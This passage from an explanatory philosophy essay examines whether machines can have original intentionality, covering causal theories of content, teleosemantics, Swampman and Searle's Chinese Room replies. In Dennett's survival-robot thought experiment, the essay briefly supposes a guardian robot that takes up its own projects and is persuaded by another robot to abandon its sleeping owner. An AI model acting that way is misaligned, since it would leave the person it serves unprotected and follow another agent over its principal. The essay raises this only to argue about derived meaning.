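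Once a system has some names of this kind, it can get others from descriptions. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by looking can learn "zebra" by hearing that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and may recognise the first one she sees. Descriptions also help with things that don't exist. A unicorn can be described as a horse with a horn, and "horse" and "horn" are each connected to things in the world. It is less clear what would ground "not" or "because". Nothing on the retina corresponds to "not", yet we need it to say that a donkey is not a horse.

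Harnad had published an answer to Searle's man in the robot a year earlier. The man can carry out any program, but turning light into a signal is a physical process, and he can't do it by following a program on paper. If he receives the camera's signals after the conversion, he isn't doing everything the robot does. If he does the camera's job by looking out himself, he sees the hamburger.

This argument is ingenious, but it helps the case for the robot less than it seems to. The sensor in a digital camera turns light into a grid of numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic, including telling horses from donkeys. The man can do all of that arithmetic with a pencil. The only step he can't do is the sensor's, and the sensor responds in the same way to every object that reflects the same light. A better defense of the robot is that the whole chain from the horse to the symbol matters,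 and the man sees only a middle part of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad later argued, in 2012, that even a robot with symbols grounded in the world could lack feeling, such as the feeling of understanding.

### What a whistle carries information about

Causal theories of content are attempts to explain which relation to the world gives a state its content. They start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010) explains. They differ over what the relation connects. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Dennis Stampe appealed to causal relations between individual things, Fodor to lawlike connections between properties, and Dretske to information.

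Dretske defined information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A kettle's whistle carries the information that the water is boiling if the probability that the water is boiling is exactly 1 given the whistle, and would have been lower without it. If a child sometimes blows the whistle for fun, so that the water is boiling on only 99 of every 100 occasions when it sounds, the whistle no longer carries that information. Dretske set this demanding standard because he wanted information to survive being passed on. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, the whistle could inform a cook that the water is boiling, and her shout could inform a guest in the garden that the kettle is whistling. But given only the shout, the probability that the water is boiling could be as low as 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so the shout would not carry the information that the water is boiling.

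Information of this kind doesn't depend on an interpreter. A tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anyone counts them. So information is a promising starting point for explaining original intentionality, and the definition doesn't exclude machines. But the rings are what Grice would call a natural sign, and natural signs, unlike beliefs, can't be false.

### A cow on a dark night

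Imagine a robot with an internal state labeled "horse". The robot enters this state when it sees a horse, but sometimes also when it sees a cow on a dark night. Suppose that 97 out of 100 occasions involve horses and three involve cows. Given the state, the probability of a horse is 0.97. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so the state doesn't carry the information that there is a horse. It does carry the information that there is a horse or a cow on a dark night, because the probability of that is 1. If the state's content is the information it carries, "horse" means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the robot makes no mistake when it enters the state in front of a cow. Lowering the required probability doesn't help, because "horse or cow on a dark night" is always at least as probable as "horse".

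Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be distinct from the problem of how beliefs can be false. A saddle on a fence can make someone think of a horse without making her believe that a horse is there. So a causal theory has to explain why "horse" doesn't mean "horse or saddle" even when the saddle causes no false belief.

Dretske's first solution relied on learning. While a child is learning the word "horse", a teacher makes sure that she uses it only for horses, and the information her inner state carries during that time fixes what the state means. If a cow later triggers that state, she is mistaken. Fodor objected that lessons don't end at any definite moment. He also pointed out that if a cow had wandered past on a dark night during the lessons, it would have triggered the state then too. The state was therefore always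 disposed to respond to both horses and cows, and it was only luck that no cow appeared. Dretske later argued that a state's meaning depends on what it has the function of indicating.

Fodor proposed his own solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Suppose engineers give the robot a better camera, so that cows on dark nights no longer set off its "horse" state but horses still do. If they instead change the robot so that horses no longer set off the state, cows will stop as well, since a cow sets it off only because the robot takes it for a horse. The link from cows depends on the link from horses, but not the reverse. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On his theory, "horse" means horse because everything else that causes it does so only because horses do, so the robot has made a mistake about the cow. The theory also covers the saddle, because saddles would not bring horses to mind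 if horses themselves didn't.

Fodor's appeal to laws between properties also lets him address the word "unicorn". It can be a law that unicorns would cause "unicorn" even if none have ever existed, much as a fire alarm would go off in a fire even if there never is one.

The theory gives a sensible result for the photocell that plays "That's red". Red tomatoes and a white wall under a red lamp both set it off only because red light does. If the photocell's state means anything, it means that there is red light, which is true in front of the wall. Fodor can therefore agree that the photocell isn't mistaken about the wall and still hold that a more complicated robot could be.

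A harder question is why the robot's state means a horse and not something nearer in the chain of causes. Horses affect the robot only through patterns of light on its camera, just as tomatoes affect the photocell only through red light, so perhaps "horse" means a certain pattern of light. Fodor's answer was that no single pattern is essential. A person can recognise a horse from in front or behind, by its neigh or by its tracks, and can learn new ways of doing so. If any one of these routes were removed, horses would still cause the thought by another, and the horse is what all the routes have in common. This answer works much better for a robot that has several senses and can learn than it does for a photocell. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* raises a related difficulty about which kinds of properties are causally responsible when something in the world produces a mental symbol.

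It also matters how we imagine breaking a link. If every horse turned bright orange overnight, horses might stop setting off the robot's state while a brown cow on a dark night still did. Fodor would say that this is the wrong way to break the link, but it is hard to explain why without assuming that the state means horse. The asymmetry itself raises a similar worry. A cow can fool someone into thinking "horse", and the natural explanation is that the person's thought already means horse. If that is the only explanation, the theory presupposes what it was meant to explain. Fodor replied that it doesn't matter what maintains the asymmetry, so long as it exists and we can describe it without mentioning meaning. This reply is coherent, but it leaves the theory without an account of what a machine has to be like for the dependence to hold.

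Philosophers still disagree about how much these theories achieved. According to the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, three philosophers with ties to Rutgers, where Fodor taught for many years, told its author that people there accepted that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The author thought Dretske, Fodor and others had made important progress. With Fodor's theory, we at least know what to look for in a machine, which Searle's critics couldn't tell us in 1980.

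### Cameras and motors today

In Fodor's terms, we need to know what a machine's response depends on, and engineers can test this. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad image classifier on photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier tended to label any animal in snow as a wolf. Wolves set off its "wolf" response only because snow did, so on Fodor's theory the response didn't mean wolf.

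A network that Wai Keen Vong and colleagues described in 2024 comes closer to what Harnad had in mind. They trained it on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six months and two years, along with transcripts of what people said to him. The network learned to match each utterance with what was in view at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the training material so that the words no longer went with the pictures, it did hardly better than guessing, so its success depended on the relation between words and things in the child's surroundings. This doesn't show that the network's "ball" meant ball, because a network can do well on this test by responding to something that usually accompanies balls, as the wolf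 classifier did with snow.

Large models also show some effect of training on images. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 English words, for instance on how strongly each word is associated with sight, smell or hand movements. The models' ratings agreed best with people's on features that have little to do with the senses or the body, such as emotional tone, less well on sensory features, and least on movement. Models whose training included images came closer to people on features related to vision. This suggests that training on images helps, but these models also differed from the others in size and in the rest of their training, so the images may not explain the whole improvement.

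On a causal theory of reference, such ratings need not show that a model's words fail to refer. Someone blind from birth may rate colour words unusually, but she can still talk about red things and be right or wrong about them. Likewise, a model's word "horse" could refer to horses even if the model knows less about how they look. Whether text alone can connect a word to horses is a further question, but a camera provides a causal connection that doesn't depend on anyone's description.

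Robots have an even more direct connection. Google DeepMind's RT-2, which Anthony Brohan and colleagues presented in 2023, takes camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot arm. Its developers divided each part of a movement, such as how far the hand should travel to the left, into 256 steps. The model produces a short string of numbers the same way it produces words, and software turns the string into movement. RT-2 had learned from text and images on the web and from records of robots at work. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model without the web training, though the earlier model was also far smaller. Searle could take the way RT-2 works as support for his argument, because the man in his robot could do its calculations by hand and never find out that one of his strings of numbers had made the arm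 pick up an apple.

Searle would therefore say that none of this evidence bears on his argument. Better results show that engineers have written or trained a better program, and his argument already allowed for any program. He attributed intentionality to dogs and monkeys, partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because they have eyes, skin and other parts made of "similar stuff to ourselves". A robot might satisfy him on the first count but not on the second, once we knew that a formal program explained its behaviour. But a causal theorist has no reason to care whether a program handles the signals. She would want to know whether apples set off the robot's "apple" state in their own right, or only because red plastic does, and could test this by changing the lighting or putting a red ball on the table.

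Action raises a problem for causal theorists too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to change how it acts. When a robot arm closes on empty air and tries again a little to the left, we naturally say that the robot misjudged where the apple was and then corrected itself. Dretske's definition of information and Fodor's asymmetric dependence concern what causes a state, so neither takes the state's own effects into account. But we can call the empty grasp a failure only if the arm was supposed to reach the apple, and in RT-2's case it was supposed to because engineers built and trained it to do so.

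## The frog, the vending machine and Swampman

A frog will snap at almost anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. In a pond that is usually a fly, but a frog in a laboratory will also swallow a lead pellet if someone tosses one its way. It is natural to call this a mistake, as with the robot arm that missed the apple, but the arm's purpose came from its engineers and the frog had none. If the frog did make a mistake, a theory of original intentionality ought to explain how it could do so without depending on anyone else's purposes.

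Teleosemantics holds that natural selection can take the place of the engineers. Past selection or learning gives a state the function of indicating or guiding something, and what the state is about depends on that function. The American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan and the British philosopher David Papineau each published a version of the view in 1984.

### How a signal can be false

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. We have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, while the noise did nothing to keep anyone alive. So pumping is the heart's function, and thumping is a side effect. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function, which is why we can call it diseased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of the view usually mean only this when they call functions "normative". They don't claim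 that hearts have a duty to pump, or that anybody intended them to.

Signals can fail in the same way. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Millikan takes the splash to mean danger because diving at a splash helped beavers survive only when there was danger. She looks at how the animals that respond to the signal have benefited, not at what usually causes it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), treats monkeys' alarm calls similarly, taking a call's content to be the circumstance in which the listeners' reaction would help them survive.

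Suppose nine splashes in ten are false alarms. A beaver that dives needlessly loses a minute's feeding, but one that fails to dive when a wolf is on the bank may die, so diving every time can still be the better strategy. On Millikan's theory, the splash would mean danger even though most splashes were false. That would be impossible under Dretske's definition of information, which requires a probability of 1. Millikan applies the same account inside a single animal, where one part of the frog's brain produces a signal and another part uses it to aim the tongue.

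### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

It is much harder to say what the frog's signal means. If it means "fly", the frog is wrong about both the pellet and an edible beetle. If it means "food", the frog is wrong about the pellet but right about the beetle. If it means "small dark moving thing", the frog is right about both, and is just unlucky that the pellet isn't food.

Fodor thought natural selection could never settle this. In a pond where all the flies are small dark moving things and all the small dark moving things are flies, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so we could describe the frog's detector either way. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Every heart that pumps also thumps, but only the pumping helped. This answers Fodor's general worry well, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties helped the frog. The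 frog caught the fly because the fly was small, dark and moving, and the fly nourished the frog because it was food.

Karen Neander, an Australian philosopher, pointed out that most biological functions form chains like this. A gene may alter an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen, which lets it graze on higher ground, and so eat better and have more young. Natural selection favoured the gene because of every effect in the chain. A theory of content therefore has to specify which of these effects determines content.

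For Millikan, the frog's signal means "food", because snapping helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped. For Neander, it means "small dark moving thing". A frog's eyes and brain can't detect whether something is nutritious, she argued, so natural selection can't have favoured them for detecting it. She also thought her answer suited the science of vision, which explains how animals get from visible features to everything else. On her account, frogs can still make mistakes. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

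In 1992 Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. This happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents something like "fewer snorf this way" rather than red. Pietroski objects that a kimu may never have seen a snorf and wouldn't recognise one, and that if someone planted a red flag in the middle of a pack of snorf, the kimu would happily walk towards it. Millikan accepts that the brain state is about snorf, and asks how a tortoise could represent something as food if animals can represent only the properties that act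 on their senses.

Neander's theory gives the more believable description of the kimu, because it fits how they would respond to the flag. But she offered it only for perception. A thought about tomorrow can't be a response to tomorrow, so her account has to be extended before it covers most of what people think about. Papineau suggests that there may be no precise answer for animals whose minds don't separate beliefs from desires. That seems tolerable for frogs, since nothing in a frog's life depends on the difference between "fly" and "food". It would be much less tolerable for us, because someone who lifts the lid of a pan and thinks "that's soup" has had a different thought from someone who thinks "that's brown".

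### A coin machine goes to Panama

Dennett thinks there is no precise answer for us either, and he argues for this with a vending machine. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts its coin tester into a state he calls Q, and sometimes a metal slug does too. We call the slug case an error only because the makers and owners want quarters. Nothing in the mechanism makes it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

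Now somebody ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama issued a quarter-balboa struck in American mints on the same metal blanks as the US quarter, and ordinary vending machines respond to both coins in the same way. A quarter-balboa that put the machine into state Q was a kind of slug in the United States, but in Panama it is the right coin and the US quarter is the slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

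Dennett agrees with Millikan that whether accepting a quarter-balboa is an error depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it would accept quarter-balboas, then the first one it accepts is a correct detection, even after ten years of work in the United States. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones acquire a meaning once someone notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work. He allows that some cases in between will have no right answer.

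Few people mind this about a vending machine, but Dennett asks us to accept it about people too. Suppose a tribe has a word, "glug", for an explosive gas that turns up in the local marshes, and all the glug they have ever come across was methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, a different gas of the same chemical family, and they call it glug. They have made a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas of that family. Nothing they have said or would say decides between the two meanings, and Dennett concludes that nothing else does. Many philosophers, including Fodor and Searle, would insist that there is a fact about what the tribe means, even if no one can find it out.

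The tribe is a good example for Dennett because the question has never come up for them, but it doesn't follow that what people mean is never settled. If a member of the tribe asks for water, there is no comparable doubt about whether he wants water or a rock.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Your children can't look after the capsule for four hundred years. You could put it in a well-chosen spot, but someone might build a motorway there, so it would be safer to put it inside a giant robot that can move. The robot will have to find energy and keep out of danger. If other people have the same idea, it will also have to compete or bargain with other robots. Since you will be asleep, it must make its own plans, and to do that it needs some ability to monitor and report its own states.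 Over the centuries it may take up projects you never thought of. Another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you.

Anyone who thinks that artefacts can have only derived intentionality must hold that this robot never really plans or decides anything. Dennett argues that the same reasoning applies to us:

1. The robot's intentionality is only derived, however clever the robot is, because a design process made it in order to preserve something else.
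2. Natural selection is also a design process. As the biologist Richard Dawkins put it, we are "survival machines" that preserve our genes.
3. Our goals can depart from whatever helps our genes, but the robot's goals can depart from its owner's too, so this is no difference between us.
4. Therefore our intentionality is derived as well.

Dennett argues that our thoughts get their meaning from natural selection. A shopping list in someone's head, he writes, has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. Genes have no thoughts from which ours could get their meaning, but he replies that genes are only the beneficiaries of the design. Natural selection produces the design without representing anything. An eye is for seeing, although nobody had the idea of an eye before there were eyes. He regards this as an advantage, because the chain of derived meanings has to begin somewhere, and here it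 begins with a process that has no thoughts. He accepts that biological functions are sometimes indeterminate, and that what we mean will therefore sometimes be indeterminate too.

The argument depends on what "derived" means. The paper list's meaning depends on people who use or interpret it, and natural selection doesn't use or interpret anything. So one can accept that natural selection gave us our intentionality and still deny that ours is derived in the same sense as the list's. Millikan's and Papineau's theories are most naturally read as accounts of where *original* intentionality comes from.

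But the same defence applies to the robot. By 2200 its designer is asleep and everyone else who knew its purpose is dead, yet it still gets about and makes plans without anyone interpreting it. It can't matter that minds went into designing the robot but not us. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for definite purposes for centuries, and nobody concludes that a sheepdog's belief that there is a sheep behind the wall really belongs to the shepherds. Dennett's story therefore supports the claim that being designed doesn't by itself make a thing's intentionality derived. It doesn't show that the robot has any original intentionality, since the dog may have its beliefs for some reason that doesn't apply to robots.

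### What Fodor, Dretske and Searle replied

The essay grew out of an exchange with Fodor. Dennett had suggested discussing a vending machine that accepts a slug, as a simple case of error. Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality. Fodor wanted to explain error by asymmetric dependence, without appealing to evolution. His theory concerns what would cause a state if things were different, so in principle it applies to a person or a machine with any history or none. This helps in a case like the robot's, but the earlier worry about what explains the asymmetry remains unresolved.

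Dretske took the idea of function more seriously than Fodor did, but he distinguished functions that people assign from functions that a system acquires for itself. His example was a bacterium that lives on the sea floor. It contains tiny magnets that pull it towards magnetic north, which for these bacteria is also downwards, away from the oxygen that would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet above one, it swims up and dies. Dretske saw no way to decide whether it has misrepresented where the oxygen is or correctly represented the direction of the nearby magnetic field. He thought an animal that can learn is different, because it can keep finding new signs of the same thing, so its state isn't about any fixed list of signs.

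Dretske therefore wrote to Dennett that it was possible in principle to build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. The survival robot would lack it on its first day and might have it after some years of experience. Dennett objected that if learning can give a state a function during one animal's life, natural selection should be able to do so over the life of a species. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and it is clear enough what the behaviour is for. Dennett is surely right that both processes can give a state a function. Learning may matter for a different reason, which is that an animal that can learn can also correct itself, unlike the cuckoo.

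Searle rejected this approach. He held that brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical powers, much as plants carry out photosynthesis. In his view, evolution explains why such brains exist, but their present powers produce intentionality. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he added that functions always depend on observers. Hearts cause blood to circulate, and we call this their function because we value survival. If that is correct, teleosemantics explains our intentionality by something that presupposes it. Its defenders can answer that their definition of function mentions only what past hearts did and how that led to present ones. Nobody has to value anything for it to be true, and they could drop the word "function" without changing the theory. Searle's positive claim is harder to assess, because he doesn't say which powers of the brain matter or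 how they make a thought be about a kettle.

### The three beliefs of a thermostat

Dennett's own account of belief is a form of interpretationism and doesn't start from function. On this account, anything whose behaviour can be predicted well enough by treating it as a believer is a believer. That may seem far too generous. In 1979 John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". When Searle asked him which beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy replied that it had three: it's too hot in here, it's too cold in here, and it's just right in here.

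McCarthy's position was more careful than it sounds. He thought that ascribing beliefs to machines was easiest to make precise for simple machines and most useful for complicated ones whose workings we don't fully know. Searle replied that if thermostats have beliefs in the same sense as our children, then so do telephones and light switches, and "the mind is everywhere". He thought a science of the mind should tell us how minds differ from thermostats. He took it as a plain fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He asked readers to consider what a thermostat would need to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational.

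The first of Dennett's two answers was to make the thermostat more complicated. A simple thermostat connected to a boiler controls the temperature of a room, but the same device could be connected to a car and control its speed, and nothing in it would register the difference. Suppose we give it eyes to see whether anyone is home and ears to hear complaints of the cold, and let it order fuel and check the windows. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could be doing, until its states could hardly be about anything except the warmth of that house. Dennett saw no moment in this process at which real belief begins.

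His other answer, in "Real Patterns" (1991), is about what makes a pattern real. Take a picture made of 900 dots in regular black and white stripes, with nine dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes in a few words and then listing the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each, takes a little over 90. The stripes are real because describing the picture as striped saves so many bits, even though the description is slightly wrong. Dennett holds that beliefs are real in the same way. Suppose a man rings his wife to say that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A neighbour who overhears can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew the position of every particle could make the same prediction, but only by an enormous calculation, and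 would have missed the pattern that the neighbour saw.

We gain almost nothing by ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, since "the metal strip bends when it's cold and closes a circuit" is just as short. So Dennett can explain why it seems silly to say a thermostat has beliefs without drawing a sharp line between things that have them and things that don't. This answers the charge that minds are everywhere fairly well, but it doesn't answer Searle's deeper complaint that a pattern which helps an observer predict something is not the same as a thought. Block's table of stored conversations is as much a problem for Dennett as it was for Keeling and Street, because its replies also form a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

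### A man made by lightning

If history gives thoughts their content, then something exactly like a person but without a history should have no thoughts. The American philosopher Donald Davidson accepted this in a presidential address in Los Angeles in March 1986, reprinted in Davidson (2001), *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends and goes on writing philosophy, and no one can tell the difference. But Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts.

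Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984. Her reply to Davidson, *On Swampkinds* (1996), notes that they reached the same verdict for different reasons. Davidson was concerned that Swampman had never learned words or got to know people, while Millikan was more concerned that he had no evolutionary history, without which nothing in his head has the function of forming beliefs.

Most people's first reaction is that this can't be right, though some of it is less strange than it seems. Swampman can't remember Davidson's wedding, since he wasn't there, and when he thinks "I'm going home", the house isn't his. It is harder to accept that he has no thoughts at all. Suppose he looks at a ripe tomato. If conscious experience depends only on the present state of the body, he has the same experience Davidson would. Then it surely seems to him that there is something red in front of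 him, and that is already a state that is about something. Dretske avoided this conclusion by holding that consciousness depends on history too, so that Swampman has no experiences either, but few people will find that easier to believe.

Dretske also tried to weaken the first reaction with an example about a car. A storm in a junkyard throws together an exact double of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the fuel level changes. Nobody designed the gauge to measure fuel, or to do anything else, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we would be tempted to call it broken. The example works for gauges but less well for thoughts, because our reason for thinking that Swampman sees the tomato isn't that somebody must have designed him to see it.

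Millikan argues that Swampman is not one of us. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs are copies of earlier frogs and natural selection has kept them alike. Psychology can generalize about human beings for the same reason, but Swampman resembles them only by luck. If people salivate, we can deduce that Davidson does, and therefore that his replica does, but she thinks there is no causal link between what human beings are like and what Swampman is like. He isn't tall or short for his species, because he has no species. His brain isn't working well or badly either, and thinking is no more its function than being made into soup would be.

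This may well show that Swampman isn't human, but whether he is thinking is a separate question. A science that covered only creatures with a common ancestry would also leave out intelligent beings from another planet. Millikan's better argument, about reference, is that only history can fix what a thought refers to. Suppose Davidson's wife has a perfect double. Davidson would react to either woman in the same way, but his thoughts are about his wife because she is the one he has known. Swampman has known neither, so nothing makes his thoughts refer to one rather than the other. The argument seems right for thoughts about particular people and places, but it doesn't show that Swampman can't think there is a tomato on the table in front of him.

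Other defenders of history-based theories say that our reactions to Swampman are irrelevant. People used the word "water" before they knew that water is H2O, and even then a liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical make-up would not have been water. Thought may likewise have a hidden nature, one that depends on history. If a theory explained the thoughts of people and animals very well, we could reasonably trust it over our opinion of a man made by lightning. However, the disagreement about the frog suggests that we shouldn't yet trust teleosemantics that much.

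Swampman poses no problem for Searle, because Swampman's brain has the right physical powers and would think from the first second. He should pose no problem for Dennett either, but Dennett's essay supports two conflicting answers. Dennett's verdict on the machine in Panama depended on whether someone had selected it for its new job, which is a matter of history. Later in the essay, he says that we judge functions more reliably from what a thing can do than from how it came about. Swampman has all of Davidson's abilities, so by that standard he presumably has Davidson's beliefs too.

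### Machines that get their states from training

Training adjusts a neural network's numbers according to the answers they lead to, so the network is neither designed in detail like a vending machine nor an accident like Swampman. It is debatable whether this counts as selection, because natural selection works on a population in which some members leave more copies than others, whereas training usually alters a single network. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many supporters of teleosemantics accept learning as a source of functions, and that Justin Garson proposed in 2011 to count cases where some things last longer than others without being copied. On a generous definition like his, a trained network could have states with functions of their own. It wouldn't matter that engineers chose what to reward, just as a sniffer dog still smells explosives even though a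 trainer decides what it gets biscuits for.

The frog's problem then returns in a new form with the classifier that learned to answer "wolf" from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. On Neander's theory, its "wolf" state should mean snow, since that is the feature to which training made it respond. On Millikan's theory, the meaning depends on what had to be true for the answer to succeed, and one candidate is that the animal was a wolf. But the training procedure only compared the answer with a label that somebody had attached to the photograph. If a husky had been mislabelled "wolf", the procedure would have favoured the answer "wolf" there too, so perhaps the state means "someone labelled this a wolf". To conclude that it means wolf, we have to mention what the people who made or used the classifier wanted, and then its intentionality starts to look derived again. The same question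 arises about whatever training rewards in a chatbot.

Copying creates no difficulty for teleosemantics. Developers copy a trained network to thousands of machines, and each copy is as it is because of the training, just as a frog has its eyes because earlier frogs had them. But if someone filled a computer's memory by tossing a coin and happened to get exactly the numbers of a trained network, the result would answer every question as the original does, and yet on Millikan's theory none of its states would be about anything.

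Davidson would require more than training. He came to think that nobody can have thoughts without communicating with somebody else, while both respond to the same things and to each other's responses. A network that has only sorted labelled photographs doesn't communicate in this way, but a robot that learned the names of things from the people it worked with might.

Dennett and Searle would each treat the fluke and the original alike. Dennett would credit both with whatever beliefs made their behaviour easiest to predict. Searle would say that they run the same program, that neither understands anything, and that training is only another way of writing the rule book. On his view, a machine would need the causal powers of a brain to mean what it says, and a history like a brain's wouldn't give it those powers.

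## The brain simulated in water pipes and the wall that runs a program

If a machine needs the causal powers of a brain, it might get them by copying a brain very closely. People at Berkeley and MIT suggested this to Searle before he published his article, and he called it the brain simulator reply. Suppose a program doesn't use Schank's scripts but simulates every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker while she reads about the burned hamburger and answers questions. It reproduces each firing at each synapse (a junction where one neuron affects another), with many processes running at once, as in a real brain. Anyone who denies that this machine understands the story seems to need to explain why the woman does.

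Searle found this an odd reply from a defender of strong AI, since the attraction of strong AI was that we could learn how the mind works without studying the brain. But he answered it by changing the room again, so that the man now operates a set of water pipes. When Chinese characters arrive, the man looks up in his English rule book which valves to open and close. Each connection in the plumbing corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and once he has turned the right valves, the answer comes out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese and, Searle says, neither do the pipes. To anyone who thinks the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle replies that the man could memorise the layout and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

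The man matters much less here than he did in the original room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he only helps the causal process along, and that motors could turn the valves instead. The example persuades us because we feel that plumbing isn't the sort of thing that understands. Leibniz appealed to a similar feeling in the *Monadology* in 1714, when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged until we could walk into it like a mill. Inside, we would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. But if we walked through a brain enlarged in the same way, we would see only neurons and squirts of chemicals, and brains do understand things. Nobody knows whether the pipes or Block's nation of telephone callers understand anything, but Searle wanted to show that the pipes don't.

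### Storms, sugar and artificial hearts

Searle argued that the simulator reproduces the pattern of the brain's firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states. He pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. He thought intentionality was a biological phenomenon like lactation or photosynthesis, and a computer can simulate every step of photosynthesis without making any sugar.

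Searle was right about storms and sugar, but some simulations are also the real thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an artificial heart merely simulates a heart, and whether people with artificial legs merely simulate walking. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator, the sum it displays is as good as the calculator's. Chalmers proposed in *The Conscious Mind* that a simulation of something is a real instance of it when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Sugar fails this test because it has to contain carbon. The comparison with photosynthesis therefore shows what would follow if understanding were like sugar, but gives no reason to think that it is. Searle's reason for thinking so was the Chinese Room argument, so any weakness in that argument also weakens the comparison.

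### What Searle allows

Searle wrote that we are machines and we think, though people sometimes take him to have said that no machine could. He held that an artefact could think too, if someone built it a nervous system enough like ours. Perhaps some quite different chemistry would also do, as it might in Martians, and he called this an empirical question. He even allowed that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that a brain must count as running some program under some description. But he denied that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program.

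The phrase "causal powers equal to those of the brain" is less demanding than it sounds. If brains produce understanding, anything else that produces it must have at least enough power to do so. It doesn't need the brain's other features, just as an aeroplane needs enough power to stay in the air but doesn't need a bird's feathers.

This is also why Searle hardly objected to what he called the many mansions reply. According to this reply, today's computers may lack the right causal powers, but engineers will one day build devices that have them, and those devices will be artificial intelligence. Searle complained only that this makes "artificial intelligence" a name for whatever succeeds, whereas strong AI was the definite claim that mental processes are computations.

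In the combination reply, a robot has a brain-shaped computer in its head that simulates every synapse of a human brain, and the robot behaves exactly like a person. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to say that such a robot had beliefs, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we then found that a man in its head was shuffling symbols by rule, he argued, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Having explained its behaviour, we would have no further reason to credit it with a mind.

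That can't be quite the right reason. A neuroscientist might one day explain every movement a dog makes by the firing of its neurons, without mentioning beliefs, but Searle wouldn't conclude that the dog had never believed anything. Explaining behaviour in terms of small parts often doesn't rule out a mind. He must therefore think that explaining it by a formal program does, and the robot was supposed to help show this.

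### Which powers?

Searle never says which of the brain's powers produce intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn accused him of treating intentionality as stuff "secreted by the brain". Boden replied that the biochemistry matters to a psychologist because of the information it carries. Pinker located the brain's powers in its patterns of interconnection, which a computer could share.

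Not knowing how something works isn't a serious fault in itself. Doctors knew for centuries that opium relieves pain before anyone isolated morphine. But they couldn't have said which other substances lacked that power, and Searle makes this kind of claim about understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had shown how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and Searle declared that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff". If it is an empirical question whether Martians can understand, it should be an empirical question for water pipes too. The Chinese room was meant to show only that running a program isn't enough to make pipes understand. Pipes probably don't understand for some other reason as well, but we believe that from common sense and his argument doesn't establish it.

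### One neuron at a time

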